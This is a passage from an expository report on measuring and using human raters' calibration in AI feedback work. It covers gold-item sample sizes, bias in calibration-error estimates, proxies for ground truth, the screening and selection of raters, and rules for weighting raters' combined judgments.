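A few gold items give only a very rough estimate of one rater's calibration. For someone who is right 75% of the time and states about the same confidence throughout, the standard error of measured overconfidence is √(0.75 × 0.25/n), where n is the number of gold items. The error is about 9 percentage points with 25 items and about 4 with 100. Suppose that 100 raters all say 75% every time and are perfectly calibrated. About 15 of these raters would appear more than 10 points overconfident by chance if each answered 25 gold items, compared with about one if each answered 100.

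The usual rules of thumb suggest fewer gold items. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied estimates of quantities such as prices and football point spreads, and asked how many gold items minimize the error in the combined answers when each rater can answer only a limited number of questions. If the developer scores raters on gold items alone, the best number is roughly the square root of the number of questions each rater answers, or 20 out of 400. That suits a developer who only wants good combined answers, because errors in scoring individual raters partly average out. They don't average out when the developer is deciding whether to dismiss one rater, and 20 items leave a standard error of almost 10 points in that rater's score.

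ECE is also too high on average in small samples. Imagine a perfectly calibrated rater who reports 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence equally often. With 25 gold items, there are five at each level, and the share of right answers among five items can't be 55% or 65%. Chance differences in either direction count as error, so the rater's average ECE is about 0.145 with 25 items and 0.07 with 100, although the true value is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), a study of machine learning models, finds that this upward bias grows as true calibration improves. A developer who compared raters with different numbers of gold items would unfairly penalize those with fewer.

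*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias, which helps most when there are many bins or few items. The result can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, but without the correction a test rejects well-calibrated models too often. *V-ECE* (2026) describes a method that fits a correction to some of the data and measures how much it improves predictions on the rest. A poor fit can only lower the measured improvement, so the method tends to understate miscalibration. With 25 gold items per rater, a developer can do better by measuring each person's simple overconfidence, in which chance errors cancel on average, and plotting a full calibration curve only for the whole group, since 200 raters would supply 5,000 answers.

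Pooling also improves the estimates for individuals. Statisticians shrink each estimate towards the group average, and shrink it more when it rests on less data:

shrunken estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true overconfidence across raters and s is the standard error of one rater's estimate. Suppose that τ is 10 points, the group is 8 points overconfident on average, and one rater appears 20 points overconfident. With 25 gold items, w is 0.57 and the shrunken estimate is 15 points. Shrinking reduces the typical error in this case from 8.7 points to 6.5. With 100 items, w is 0.84 and the estimate is 18 points.

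Shrinking does not change the order of raters who have answered the same number of gold items with similar accuracy, so it cannot fix a ranking based on too little data. It helps when raters have answered different numbers of items, or when the developer needs to know how large a correction to make. In a simulation in *Cheaper and Better* (2015) with 31 workers and 10 control questions, a related method that penalized noisy estimates of reliability chose slightly fewer workers and produced better results than one that used the estimates unadjusted.

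Discrimination takes more data to measure than average confidence does. Fox, McDonogh and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, used a phone game in which people chose the picture with more dots and rated their confidence. With only 40 trials, average confidence had a correlation of 0.90 between halves of a session and 0.86 between sessions. But efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, had a correlation of only 0.04 between halves when 52 people played a longer version.

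Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of discrimination and efficiency. Their average split-half correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Results still varied from day to day, and for efficiency, reliability across days was 0.23 with 100 trials and only 0.42 with 400. The most stable measure, the difference between a person's average confidence in right and wrong answers, reached 0.75 with 400 trials, but it depends heavily on how well the person does the task. These were simple visual tasks, and raters of AI outputs might differ more from one another, which would raise reliability. Even so, a developer can learn a rater's usual level of confidence in an afternoon but needs several sessions to learn whether that rater can spot their own errors.

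### When gold items mislead

Gold items should have answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the work, as Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend. They suggest using a reward model to find comparisons with a clear winner. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched human choices more than 90% of the time on the 10% of items where its confidence was highest. In their experiment with 90 annotators, mistakes on gold items chosen this way were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than mistakes on obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option".

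Items with a clear winner are good for catching careless raters but bad for measuring calibration, because they are the easiest. People tend to be more overconfident on hard items than on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), so a rater could look well calibrated on such a test and be badly overconfident on ordinary work. Easy items also hide differences in skill. In the crowdsourcing platform data in *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but hardly any better on easy ones.

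Gold items can also be too tricky. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people are good judges of how reliable their knowledge is, but that researchers make them look overconfident by choosing unrepresentative questions. One example is the rule that a West German city with a team in the top football league is larger than a city without one, which was true for 91% of such pairs. Someone who used the rule and stated 91% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on a random sample of those pairs. If a quizmaster picked surprising pairs and the rule worked for only 60% of them, the same person would look 31 points overconfident. A developer who builds a gold set from past disputes could make raters look overconfident in the same way.

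It is safer to draw gold items at random from the real work and have experts settle them. Experts won't be able to settle some of the hardest items, so even this set will be somewhat too easy. Raters' confidence provides a partial check on the difference in difficulty. If their confidence averages 85% on gold items and 72% on everything else, the gold items are probably easier.

A rater's measured calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a safety rater correctly flags 90% of harmful outputs, correctly clears 90% of harmless ones, and states 90% confidence every time. If half the gold items are harmful, the rater is right 90% of the time after either verdict and looks perfectly calibrated. If only 5% of real outputs are harmful, the rater is still right 90% of the time overall, but only 32% of the outputs they flag are harmful, while over 99% of those they clear are harmless.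 The developer would need to give the gold items the same mix as the real work, or reweight them to match it, and check calibration separately for each verdict.

Raters may also learn to recognize gold items, so a developer has to keep making new ones. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few gold items, workers can collaborate to identify them and take extra care with them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) adds that workers flag items that come up repeatedly, and that crowdsourcing is most common where known answers are hard to get.

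New gold items also help when the work changes, for example when the AI system improves and its errors become subtler. If one item in ten is gold, a rater's latest 100 gold items span 1,000 items of work, so a change in one person's calibration will show up late. If 200 raters each answer five gold items in a week, their 1,000 pooled answers will reveal a shift across raters much sooner.

### Questions without a known answer

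Many questions have a right answer that nobody knows yet. For these, a developer can use a substitute for the right answer, but any errors in the substitute will affect the measured calibration.

Counting a decision as wrong only if somebody later reverses it misses errors that nobody challenges. Suppose a moderator states 85% confidence and is right 80% of the time, and users appeal successfully against a quarter of the errors. Only 5% of the decisions are reversed, so the moderator appears to be right 95% of the time and looks 10 points underconfident instead of 5 points overconfident. If supervisors mainly review decisions with low confidence, they will find most errors there, and the moderator will seem better at spotting their own mistakes than they are. A developer can avoid both problems by having supervisors review a random sample without seeing the original verdict or confidence,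 though the supervisors will still make some errors.

Delayed outcomes, such as whether approved code later crashes, do not depend on anyone's opinion. But the task may have changed by the time they arrive, and they often exist for only some decisions. For example, nobody learns whether rejected code would have crashed. An outcome can also be a poor measure of the rater's judgment, since faulty code may run for years without meeting the conditions that make it fail.

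A rater's agreement with peers is quick to measure and available for every item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler cite earlier work in which agreement predicted workers' reliability almost as well as true answers did, and much better than workers' own assessments. However, they show that each person's bias cannot be measured from agreement alone, because there is no fixed zero point to measure it from. If all raters are overconfident about the same misconception, they will confirm one another's errors.

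When a peer's answers stand in for the truth, even independent errors distort a rater's measured calibration. For example, a peer might say yes in 90% of cases where the true answer is yes and in 20% of cases where it is no. If a perfectly calibrated rater gives each item in a group a 10% chance of yes, the peer will say yes to 27% of them (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%), and the rater's estimates will look 17 points too low. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain that using more items generally doesn't remove this bias, and that taking a majority vote may not either. Their correction subtracts the peer's rate of false yeses from the observed rate of yeses, then divides by the difference between the peer's two rates. Here that gives (27 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 10%.

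The developer rarely knows a peer's error rates. Hanada and Futami estimate them from the pattern of several people's answers. They assume that people err independently once the true answer is fixed, and that error rates do not vary with the predicted probability. Both assumptions are doubtful for human raters, who tend to go wrong on the same hard items. In the tests with human annotations, whether a recalibration appeared to help could depend on which labels were treated as the truth.

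Peer-prediction payments use other raters' reports to reward honesty when no answer is available. The simplest kind pays for similarity, which encourages raters to guess the popular answer. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) offers a better method, which scores a probability against a peer's answer and corrects for the peer's errors. Let e₀ be the chance that the peer wrongly says yes and e₁ the chance that the peer wrongly says no. Let S₁ and S₀ be the Brier scores that the rater would get if the true answer were yes and no. The surrogate score is

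- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says yes
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says no.

With the same peer (e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.1), a rater who gives yes a probability of 80% scores −0.046 if the peer says yes and 0.811 if the peer says no. When the true answer is yes, these scores average 0.04, which is the Brier score the rater would get against the true answer. Individual scores of this kind are much noisier than Brier scores, so the developer needs more items.

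The method also depends on knowing the substitute's error rates, and *Replication Markets* (2020) calls finding such a substitute the remaining challenge. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes building one from everyone's predictions, for example by averaging them and pushing the result towards 0 or 1, but this reintroduces any mistakes the raters share. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) stresses that the scores people actually receive should also track the quality of their work. A payment rule can make honesty the best strategy on average and still rank raters badly. A small random sample of cases that experts have settled is therefore more useful for measuring calibration than any of these payment rules, and a developer can use agreement with peers to extend it.

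### Matters of preference

Some questions have no objectively right answer. If a rater is 90% sure that one poem is better than another, nobody can say whether the rater is overconfident until the developer defines what counts as a right answer.

Calibration can be measured against the distribution of human preferences instead of a single correct answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this for AI systems that evaluate other systems' answers. By this standard, a human rater who gives an answer 70% is right if 70% of the relevant people prefer it. Checking this requires many votes on each item, but Jiang and colleagues found that fewer responses can approximate the distribution for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Two or three numerical ratings per item tracked the distribution of 100 votes fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7 after conversion. Results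 might differ for matters of taste.

Votes also measure disagreement between annotators rather than the doubt each one has. Collins and colleagues point out that if all annotators are 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, they will all vote for the first, so the vote will be unanimous even though everyone is almost undecided.

Another definition of the better answer is the one that suits a particular user. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* chose the answer that would better suit a described persona, and were told that correctness was not the criterion. A developer could test their confidence against the choices of real people who fit the description. If raters report only their own taste, a developer can show them the same pair again later to see whether they choose the same answer. That tests consistency, so a rater who always prefers long answers would pass.

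The same rater can be well calibrated under one definition and overconfident under another. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and that a rater is 95% sure the gentle one is better. This judgment is a confident error if treated as a prediction of what most users want, but it may accurately report the rater's own taste. A developer who dismissed such raters as overconfident would remove a minority's preferences from the data. To avoid this, the developer can ask separately which answer is factually correct and which one the rater prefers, and measure calibration only on the factual question.

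## Choosing whom to keep as a rater

Developers can decide which raters to keep by measuring their accuracy and calibration, but AI companies have mostly looked for raters who agree with the company's researchers. Organizers of forecasting tournaments have picked their best forecasters by Brier score, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy, and have followed them for several years.

### How AI companies have screened raters

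*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes in detail how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or sexual content, and ranked several AI answers to the same prompt. OpenAI compared both results with its researchers' labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The soft cut-offs were 75% for agreement and 6 for writing, but the final choice was subjective.

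Screening candidates by their agreement with the researchers can favour people who share the researchers' mistakes. Suppose the researchers are right on 90% of two-choice items. A candidate who is right on 80%, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, will agree with them on 74% of items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and miss a 75% cut-off. A candidate who is right on only 76%, but makes every mistake the researchers make, will agree with them on 86% and pass.

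OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. This suggests that people who agree with researchers on a test won't necessarily agree more with one another at work, though it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what five companies had published about training six families of models in *Decoding Alignment*. For the 2022 work that preceded its first Claude model, Anthropic mainly recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk with Amazon's "master" qualification and kept the most prolific. It did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality, partly because it hoped for more diverse data. Meta tested candidate raters for Llama 2 on reading, writing and understanding of its guidelines, though it may have tested only those who wrote example answers. None of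 the screening Chalkidis describes tested calibration.

More recent company documents contain very little about how raters are chosen. Chalkidis found nothing on the subject in OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 onward, or in those on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, lists agreement between annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria. Some researchers rely on credentials. For a study of people working with AI, described in *GIM* (2026), the data-labeling company Labelbox checked participants' credentials, and the researchers approved each profile before work began.

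### From superforecasters to superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed experiments to learn who is good at judging debates. They hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Researchers might pick them, for example, by comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think. Irving and Askell cautioned that good filters might not exist, and that any filter could bias the choice of judges.

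Researchers can test a filter only on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The proposal therefore depends on people who judge well on the first kind also judging well on the second. Expertise often fails to carry over in this way, but Irving and Askell thought judging ability could, because evaluating an argument is a different skill from knowing a subject.

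Their model was the Good Judgment Project, a research group that included Philip Tetlock. It competed in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, five university groups forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the group with the best Brier score won.

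The Good Judgment Project ranked its volunteers by Brier score after each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and invited the top 2% in each experimental condition to be "superforecasters" the following season. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains that people who skipped a question received the median score for it, so avoiding hard questions gave them no direct advantage.

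*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years without falling back towards the average. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and individual performance had a year-to-year correlation of 0.65. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite lower correlations, of 0.37 and 0.44, between leaderboard ranks in successive seasons.

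Selection alone probably does not explain why so many superforecasters kept their status. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65 from one year to the next, only about a quarter of the top 2% should finish there again. The project also put its superforecasters into elite teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of these teams were more likely than others to share news and ask one another questions. Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created.

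The 2% cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary. In the forum discussion *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a superforecaster writes that much the same group did well each year but that there was no sharp break at 2%. A developer with a similar ranking of raters could reasonably keep many more than the top 2%.

### Which measurements predict later accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and tested how well measurements from one half predicted accuracy on the other. The table gives each correlation, with accuracy measured by Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty.

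| Measurement | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Calibration was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two halves, compared with 0.74 for discrimination. It predicted accuracy less well than discrimination did because most of these forecasters were already quite well calibrated, and the best stood out mainly for their discrimination. However, discrimination in the forecasters' sense also reflects how much a person knows. Calibration might separate crowdworkers better than it separated these volunteers, because crowdworkers may differ more in overconfidence.

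There is some evidence that asking candidates for their confidence improves an entry test. In two seasons of a later tournament, overconfidence on a political knowledge quiz correlated at about 0.15 with worse forecasts, while the share of wrong answers correlated at about 0.1. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them is small. But a developer that already gives candidates a quiz could also ask how confident they are in their answers with little extra effort.

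Tetlock's earlier study of political experts is further evidence that calibration and discrimination carry over only partly between subjects. The correlation between experts' scores inside and outside their specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination.

A developer can measure how close each rater's forecasts are to the crowd's before anyone knows the answers. The correlation was 0.52 even when using only people's first forecasts on each question. But the crowd was usually right on these questions. Where most raters share a mistake, choosing raters by their closeness to the crowd would reject the few who notice it.

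### When decisiveness looks like expertise

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied reviewers who check an AI system's work every day. Their employer, Docyt, sells accounting software in which an AI model assigns each transaction a category, which a professional bookkeeper confirms or corrects. The company uses the corrections to train the model. Between December 2025 and June 2026, 483 reviewers made 541,621 decisions for 1,184 businesses and confirmed the model's answer 71% of the time.

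The study treated each combination of a reviewer and a business as a separate case, which it called a pair, and analysed the 3,579 pairs with at least 20 decisions. It counted a correction as having survived if no other reviewer later overturned it. Sinha and Pandey then built a profile of expertise from behaviour alone:

profile = 0.4 × time score + 0.3 × (1 − share of own decisions later revised) + 0.3 × consistency

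Reviewers who averaged 30 to 300 seconds per review got the highest time score, and those who averaged under 10 seconds got half that score. Consistency measured how long a reviewer kept making the same kind of decision, such as confirming several answers in a row.

The profile pointed the wrong way. Corrections survived 68.8% of the time among pairs with high profiles and 98.7% among pairs with low ones. Sinha and Pandey then took the pairs that seldom revised their own decisions and divided them by survival:

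| Pairs that seldom revised their decisions | Number of pairs | Average profile | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of 85% or more ("expert") | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| Survival below 85% ("overconfident") | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

The paper concludes that a reviewer's value depends mainly on calibration, and that calibration is a stable trait. As evidence of stability, it reports that survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% whether a reviewer had worked on a business's books for less than a week or more than 16 weeks.

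The study did not measure calibration in the usual sense, because nobody asked the reviewers how confident they were. Quick decisions and few revisions may reflect confidence, but they may also reflect boredom, time pressure or easy accounts. The contrast between 5.2% and 99.2% is partly circular, because the study used survival both to form the groups and to compare them. The difference in profiles, 76.2 against 70.1, is a real finding but much less dramatic.

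The "overconfident" reviewers probably made very few corrections. All reviewers together made about 157,000 corrections, and if 98.4% survived, as in one of the study's overall figures, others overturned only about 2,500. Even if all of these came from the group's 577 pairs, they would average between four and five per pair. Some pairs may have made no corrections, and Sinha and Pandey do not explain whether they excluded such pairs or counted their survival as zero. A reviewer who confirms almost everything would also have long runs of identical decisions, which raise the profile. The group may therefore consist largely of people who approved the model's answers without much thought, rather than people who were sure of bad corrections.

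Survival, like any measure based on later reversals, also misses errors that nobody challenges, and recent corrections have had less time to be overturned. The measure ignores confirmations, so a reviewer who approved hundreds of the model's errors and made one good correction would score 100%. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that an outside source of truth would be better, but argue that the gap between the groups is too large for noise to explain. That argument is weak if each reviewer in the low group made only a handful of corrections.

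The result on experience has similar problems. Survival was already close to 100% in the first week, so it had little room to rise. Bookkeepers with ten years of experience counted as new when they took on another client. And a flat average does not establish that the same people stay good or bad, as a stable trait would require.

Sinha and Pandey tried to estimate how much each pair contributed to the model, but the estimates correlated only with the number of decisions the pair had made (r = 0.24). The model learned from what amounted to a majority vote, so removing one reviewer seldom changed the outcome. Removing a whole group that almost never corrected the model changed the share of confirmed answers by only 0.31 percentage points. Choosing the right individuals should matter more where one person's verdict is final.

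Sinha and Pandey also trained a second model to estimate whether a reviewer would confirm the first model's answer. It picked the 20% of transactions it rated least likely to be confirmed, and the reviewers judged that 92.5% of these needed correcting. The remaining 80% contained 29.1% of all the corrections, compared with 36.3% when the first model's own confidence was used to choose which transactions to send for review. This supports calibrating the AI system's confidence, but it does not show that calibrated humans are better reviewers.

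The authors' employer has a commercial interest in the system, and the data come from its private records. The study is still a useful warning against rewarding decisiveness. A developer that promoted raters for working steadily and rarely changing their minds could end up promoting those who approve everything. The study provides much less support for choosing raters by how well calibrated their stated confidence is.

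### Selecting raters who will have AI help

Calibration may deserve more weight in selection if raters will have an AI assistant. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 2025 study by Caplin and colleagues in which better-calibrated people gained more from AI help. People with good calibration but low initial ability may gain the most.

For example, suppose an AI assistant is right 85% of the time and two raters are each right 60% of the time without it. One rater knows these rates and adopts the assistant's answer whenever it differs from their own, which raises their accuracy to 85%. The other is 90% sure of every answer they give, ignores the assistant and stays at 60%. A test of unaided accuracy would rank the two raters equally.

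The first rater, however, no longer provides an independent check. If the job is to catch the assistant's errors, a rater who always defers to it adds nothing, however accurate the final answers are. A developer choosing overseers for an AI system would need to test whether they can tell when to defer, using gold items that the AI sometimes gets wrong.

### What selection costs

Strict selection requires many candidates. A developer that wanted 200 raters and kept only the top 2% would have to test 10,000 people. If each answered 100 gold items, the testing alone would take a million judgments.

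The people who pass will also, on average, be less accurate than their test scores suggest. Suppose that candidates' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each answers 25 gold items, the top tenth will score about 18 points above average, but their true accuracy will be only about 4 points above average. With 100 items, they will score about 12 points above average, and their true accuracy will be about 7 points above. Testing the successful candidates again on new items gives a fairer estimate of their accuracy and removes some who passed by luck.

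Selection can also make raters' errors more alike. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict on a two-choice item is right about 90% of the time. If their errors are identical, the figure is only 80%. A developer that chooses people for agreeing with the same researchers, or with one another, risks losing much of the benefit of having several raters.

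The pools of raters were already narrow in the early projects that published details. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. All of Anthropic's raters for its 2022 work lived in the United States, and more than 70% had a degree. If some groups are less used to expressing doubt as a percentage, a strict calibration test could narrow the pool further. A few practice questions before the test would help distinguish unfamiliarity with the scale from poor judgment.

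Rejecting an accurate rater only for overconfidence is usually wasteful, because a formula may be able to correct the stated probabilities. It makes more sense to reject people whose answers are wrong too often for the job. Among raters with similar accuracy, a developer can prefer those who tend to be less confident when they are wrong. It can also use calibration to choose between candidates, but only if it plans to use their probabilities without correcting them.

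## Weighting raters when their judgments are combined

Developers often collect several judgments on the same item, such as labels from five crowdworkers or verdicts from several debate judges, and must combine them into one answer. They can count every judgment equally or give some raters more weight. The best weights depend on how often each rater is right, so a developer that weights raters by their stated confidence will give overconfident raters too much influence.

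### The best rule for independent raters

Suppose that several raters answer a yes-or-no question, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Rater i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct, and the raters err independently. If the true answer is yes, rater i votes yes with probability pᵢ and no with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the true answer is no, the two probabilities swap. Independence means that the probability of a whole set of votes is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Dividing that product for a true yes by the product for a true no gives the odds of yes, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

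log-odds of yes = (sum of wᵢ over those who voted yes) − (sum of wᵢ over those who voted no), where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The group should answer yes if the total is above zero. No other rule is right more often, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible pattern of votes. Nitzan and Paroush studied the problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) for groups such as the department heads of a firm, who share a goal but differ in ability. Berend and Sapir's *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* gives the rule both as a product of odds and as a sum of logarithms. If the prior probability of yes, q, is not 50%, the developer adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the total.

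A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and the weight rises to 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. One vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time exactly balances two opposing votes from raters who are right 75% of the time. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no.

Weights change the verdict only if the raters' accuracies differ enough. In a group of three, one rater has to outweigh the other two combined. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, no rater does, so a simple majority is the best rule. With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, the best rater should decide alone, which makes the group right 90% of the time, compared with 83% under a simple majority. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general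 conditions under which a simple majority is best, and those under which the best rule is a majority vote among only the most competent members.

### What one overconfident rater can do

Three raters who are each right 80% of the time say yes. A fourth, who is right 70% of the time but claims to be 99% sure, says no. With weights based on true accuracy, the log-odds of yes are 3 × 1.39 − 0.85 = 3.31, which is a probability of 96%. If the developer uses the claimed 99% for the fourth rater, the log-odds are 3 × 1.39 − 4.60 = −0.44, which lowers the probability of yes to 39% and changes the verdict to no.

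A weight of 4.60 is more than the other three raters' combined weight, so the fourth rater decides every item and the group is right only 70% of the time. Any claim above 98.5% would have the same effect. With true weights, the fourth rater never changes the verdict, and the group is right 90% of the time.

Simpler methods limit the harm. The table compares them on this example and over many items, with ties settled by a coin flip. It assumes the other three raters always state 80% confidence.

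| Method | Probability of yes in the example | Verdicts right over many items |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights from true accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Log-odds weights, with the fourth rater's claim taken at face value | 39% | 70% |
| Simple majority (share of votes) | 75% | 87% |
| Average of stated probabilities | 60% | 85% |
| Log-odds weights without the fourth rater | 98% | 90% |

Averaging the stated probabilities is one form of confidence-weighted vote. It is safer than adding log-odds because one of four raters can move the average by at most 25 percentage points. But the average here is 60% when the evidence supports 96%, so it greatly understates how certain the group should be.

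Stated confidence is still useful if it is well calibrated, because it lets a rater's weight change from item to item. Rater B from the first section states 90% confidence on half the items and is right on 90% of those, but is right on only 50% of the rest. Suppose B works with two raters who are right 70% of the time on every item. If B is always weighted by overall accuracy, which is also 70%, the group is right 78.4% of the time. If B's weight follows B's stated confidence, B decides the items where B is 90% confident and gets no weight on the rest, and the group is right 80% of the time. If B claimed 90% confidence on every item, B would decide everything and the group's accuracy would fall to 70%. In this example, weighting B by stated confidence raises the group's accuracy by less than 2 points if B is well calibrated, and lowers it by more than 8 if B claims 90% confidence on everything.

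### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without gold items. It starts with provisional answers, usually from a majority vote. It then compares each rater's answers with the provisional ones to estimate how often that rater mistakes one answer for another. It uses these error rates to calculate new probabilities for the answers, much as in the log-odds rule, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Raters who agree more often with the emerging consensus end up with more weight.

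*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well calibrated the combined answers are, using 39 sets of human labels for tasks such as identifying images, judging the sentiment of a text and spotting toxic comments. Majority vote, with the share of votes as its probability, was underconfident on average, and Dawid-Skene was overconfident.

The log-odds rule shows that vote shares understate the majority's chance of being right. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time and split four to one, the majority answer has a 98.5% chance of being right, but its share of the vote is 80%. Adding raters does not fix this. If the average rater is right 70% of the time, the right answer's share settles near 70% as the group grows, while the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, under fairly general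 conditions, vote shares in a very large group are calibrated only if the raters are practically always right. Dawid-Skene's estimates are probably overconfident because the method treats raters as independent, and real raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Singer and colleagues tried two corrections. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes the probabilities less extreme when T is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. The best T is found using items with known answers. Their own method averages the probabilities from majority vote, Dawid-Skene and the method being corrected, then applies temperature scaling. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the datasets.

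| | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 39 datasets | 11.98% | 10.64% | 8.48% |
| Dawid-Skene, all 39 datasets | 13.58% | 5.88% | 7.17% |
| Majority vote, 6 large datasets with many raters per item | 12.31% | 4.49% | 1.92% |
| Dawid-Skene, the same 6 datasets | 5.44% | 1.64% | 2.24% |

Averaging improves majority vote, but Dawid-Skene does slightly better with temperature scaling alone. Averaging probably helps majority vote because a unanimous vote produces a probability of exactly 100%, which temperature scaling cannot change. Unanimous votes are common when only a few people rate each item, and averaging them with Dawid-Skene's results can bring the probability below 100%. A developer that already uses Dawid-Skene can skip the averaging.

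Corrections can also make calibration worse. In one task, Singer and colleagues had eleven language models judge whether one statement follows from another. The vote shares were already well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 1.98%, but temperature scaling raised the error to 11.86%.

### Weighting raters by what they add

A rater can have a good record and still add nothing to a group, because everyone else would have given the same answers. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure each person's contribution. They score the group's average forecast on past questions with and without that person:

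contribution = average of (group's score with the rater − group's score without the rater)

For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 75. The method drops forecasters with negative contributions and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 current events that volunteers had forecast on a public website. Of the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, about 220 had positive contributions. They calculated the weights for each event from the other events only, so no weight depended on the outcome it was used to predict.

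| How the forecasts of the 420 people were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors only, equal weights | 86.5 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 83.7 |
| Everyone, weighted by own past score | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. About 60% of that gain came from choosing whom to keep and 40% from weighting those people unequally. Weights based on people's own past scores did worse than no weights. Budescu and Chen argue that because forecasts are highly correlated, nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly on many questions, so a person's own score is a poor measure of what they know that others don't. Contribution weights favor people who are right when most of the group is wrong.

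On 90 later events, contribution weights raised the average score from 83.6 to 87.9 and beat the unweighted average on 71, but they lowered the score on the 16 economic questions from 83.7 to 78.6. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) then applied the weights to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

A rater's contribution can favour overconfidence, so it does not measure calibration. In the four-rater example, the average forecast of the three accurate raters would score 87.8 over many items. Adding the rater who claims 99% lowers the score to 87.7, a contribution of about −0.2. If the same rater honestly said 70%, the contribution would be about −1.0. This happens because averaging the probabilities of independent raters gives results that are too close to 50%, and one extreme forecast partly offsets that. A developer could avoid this problem by correcting each rater's probabilities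 and combining them by log-odds before measuring contributions.

### Cooke's classical model

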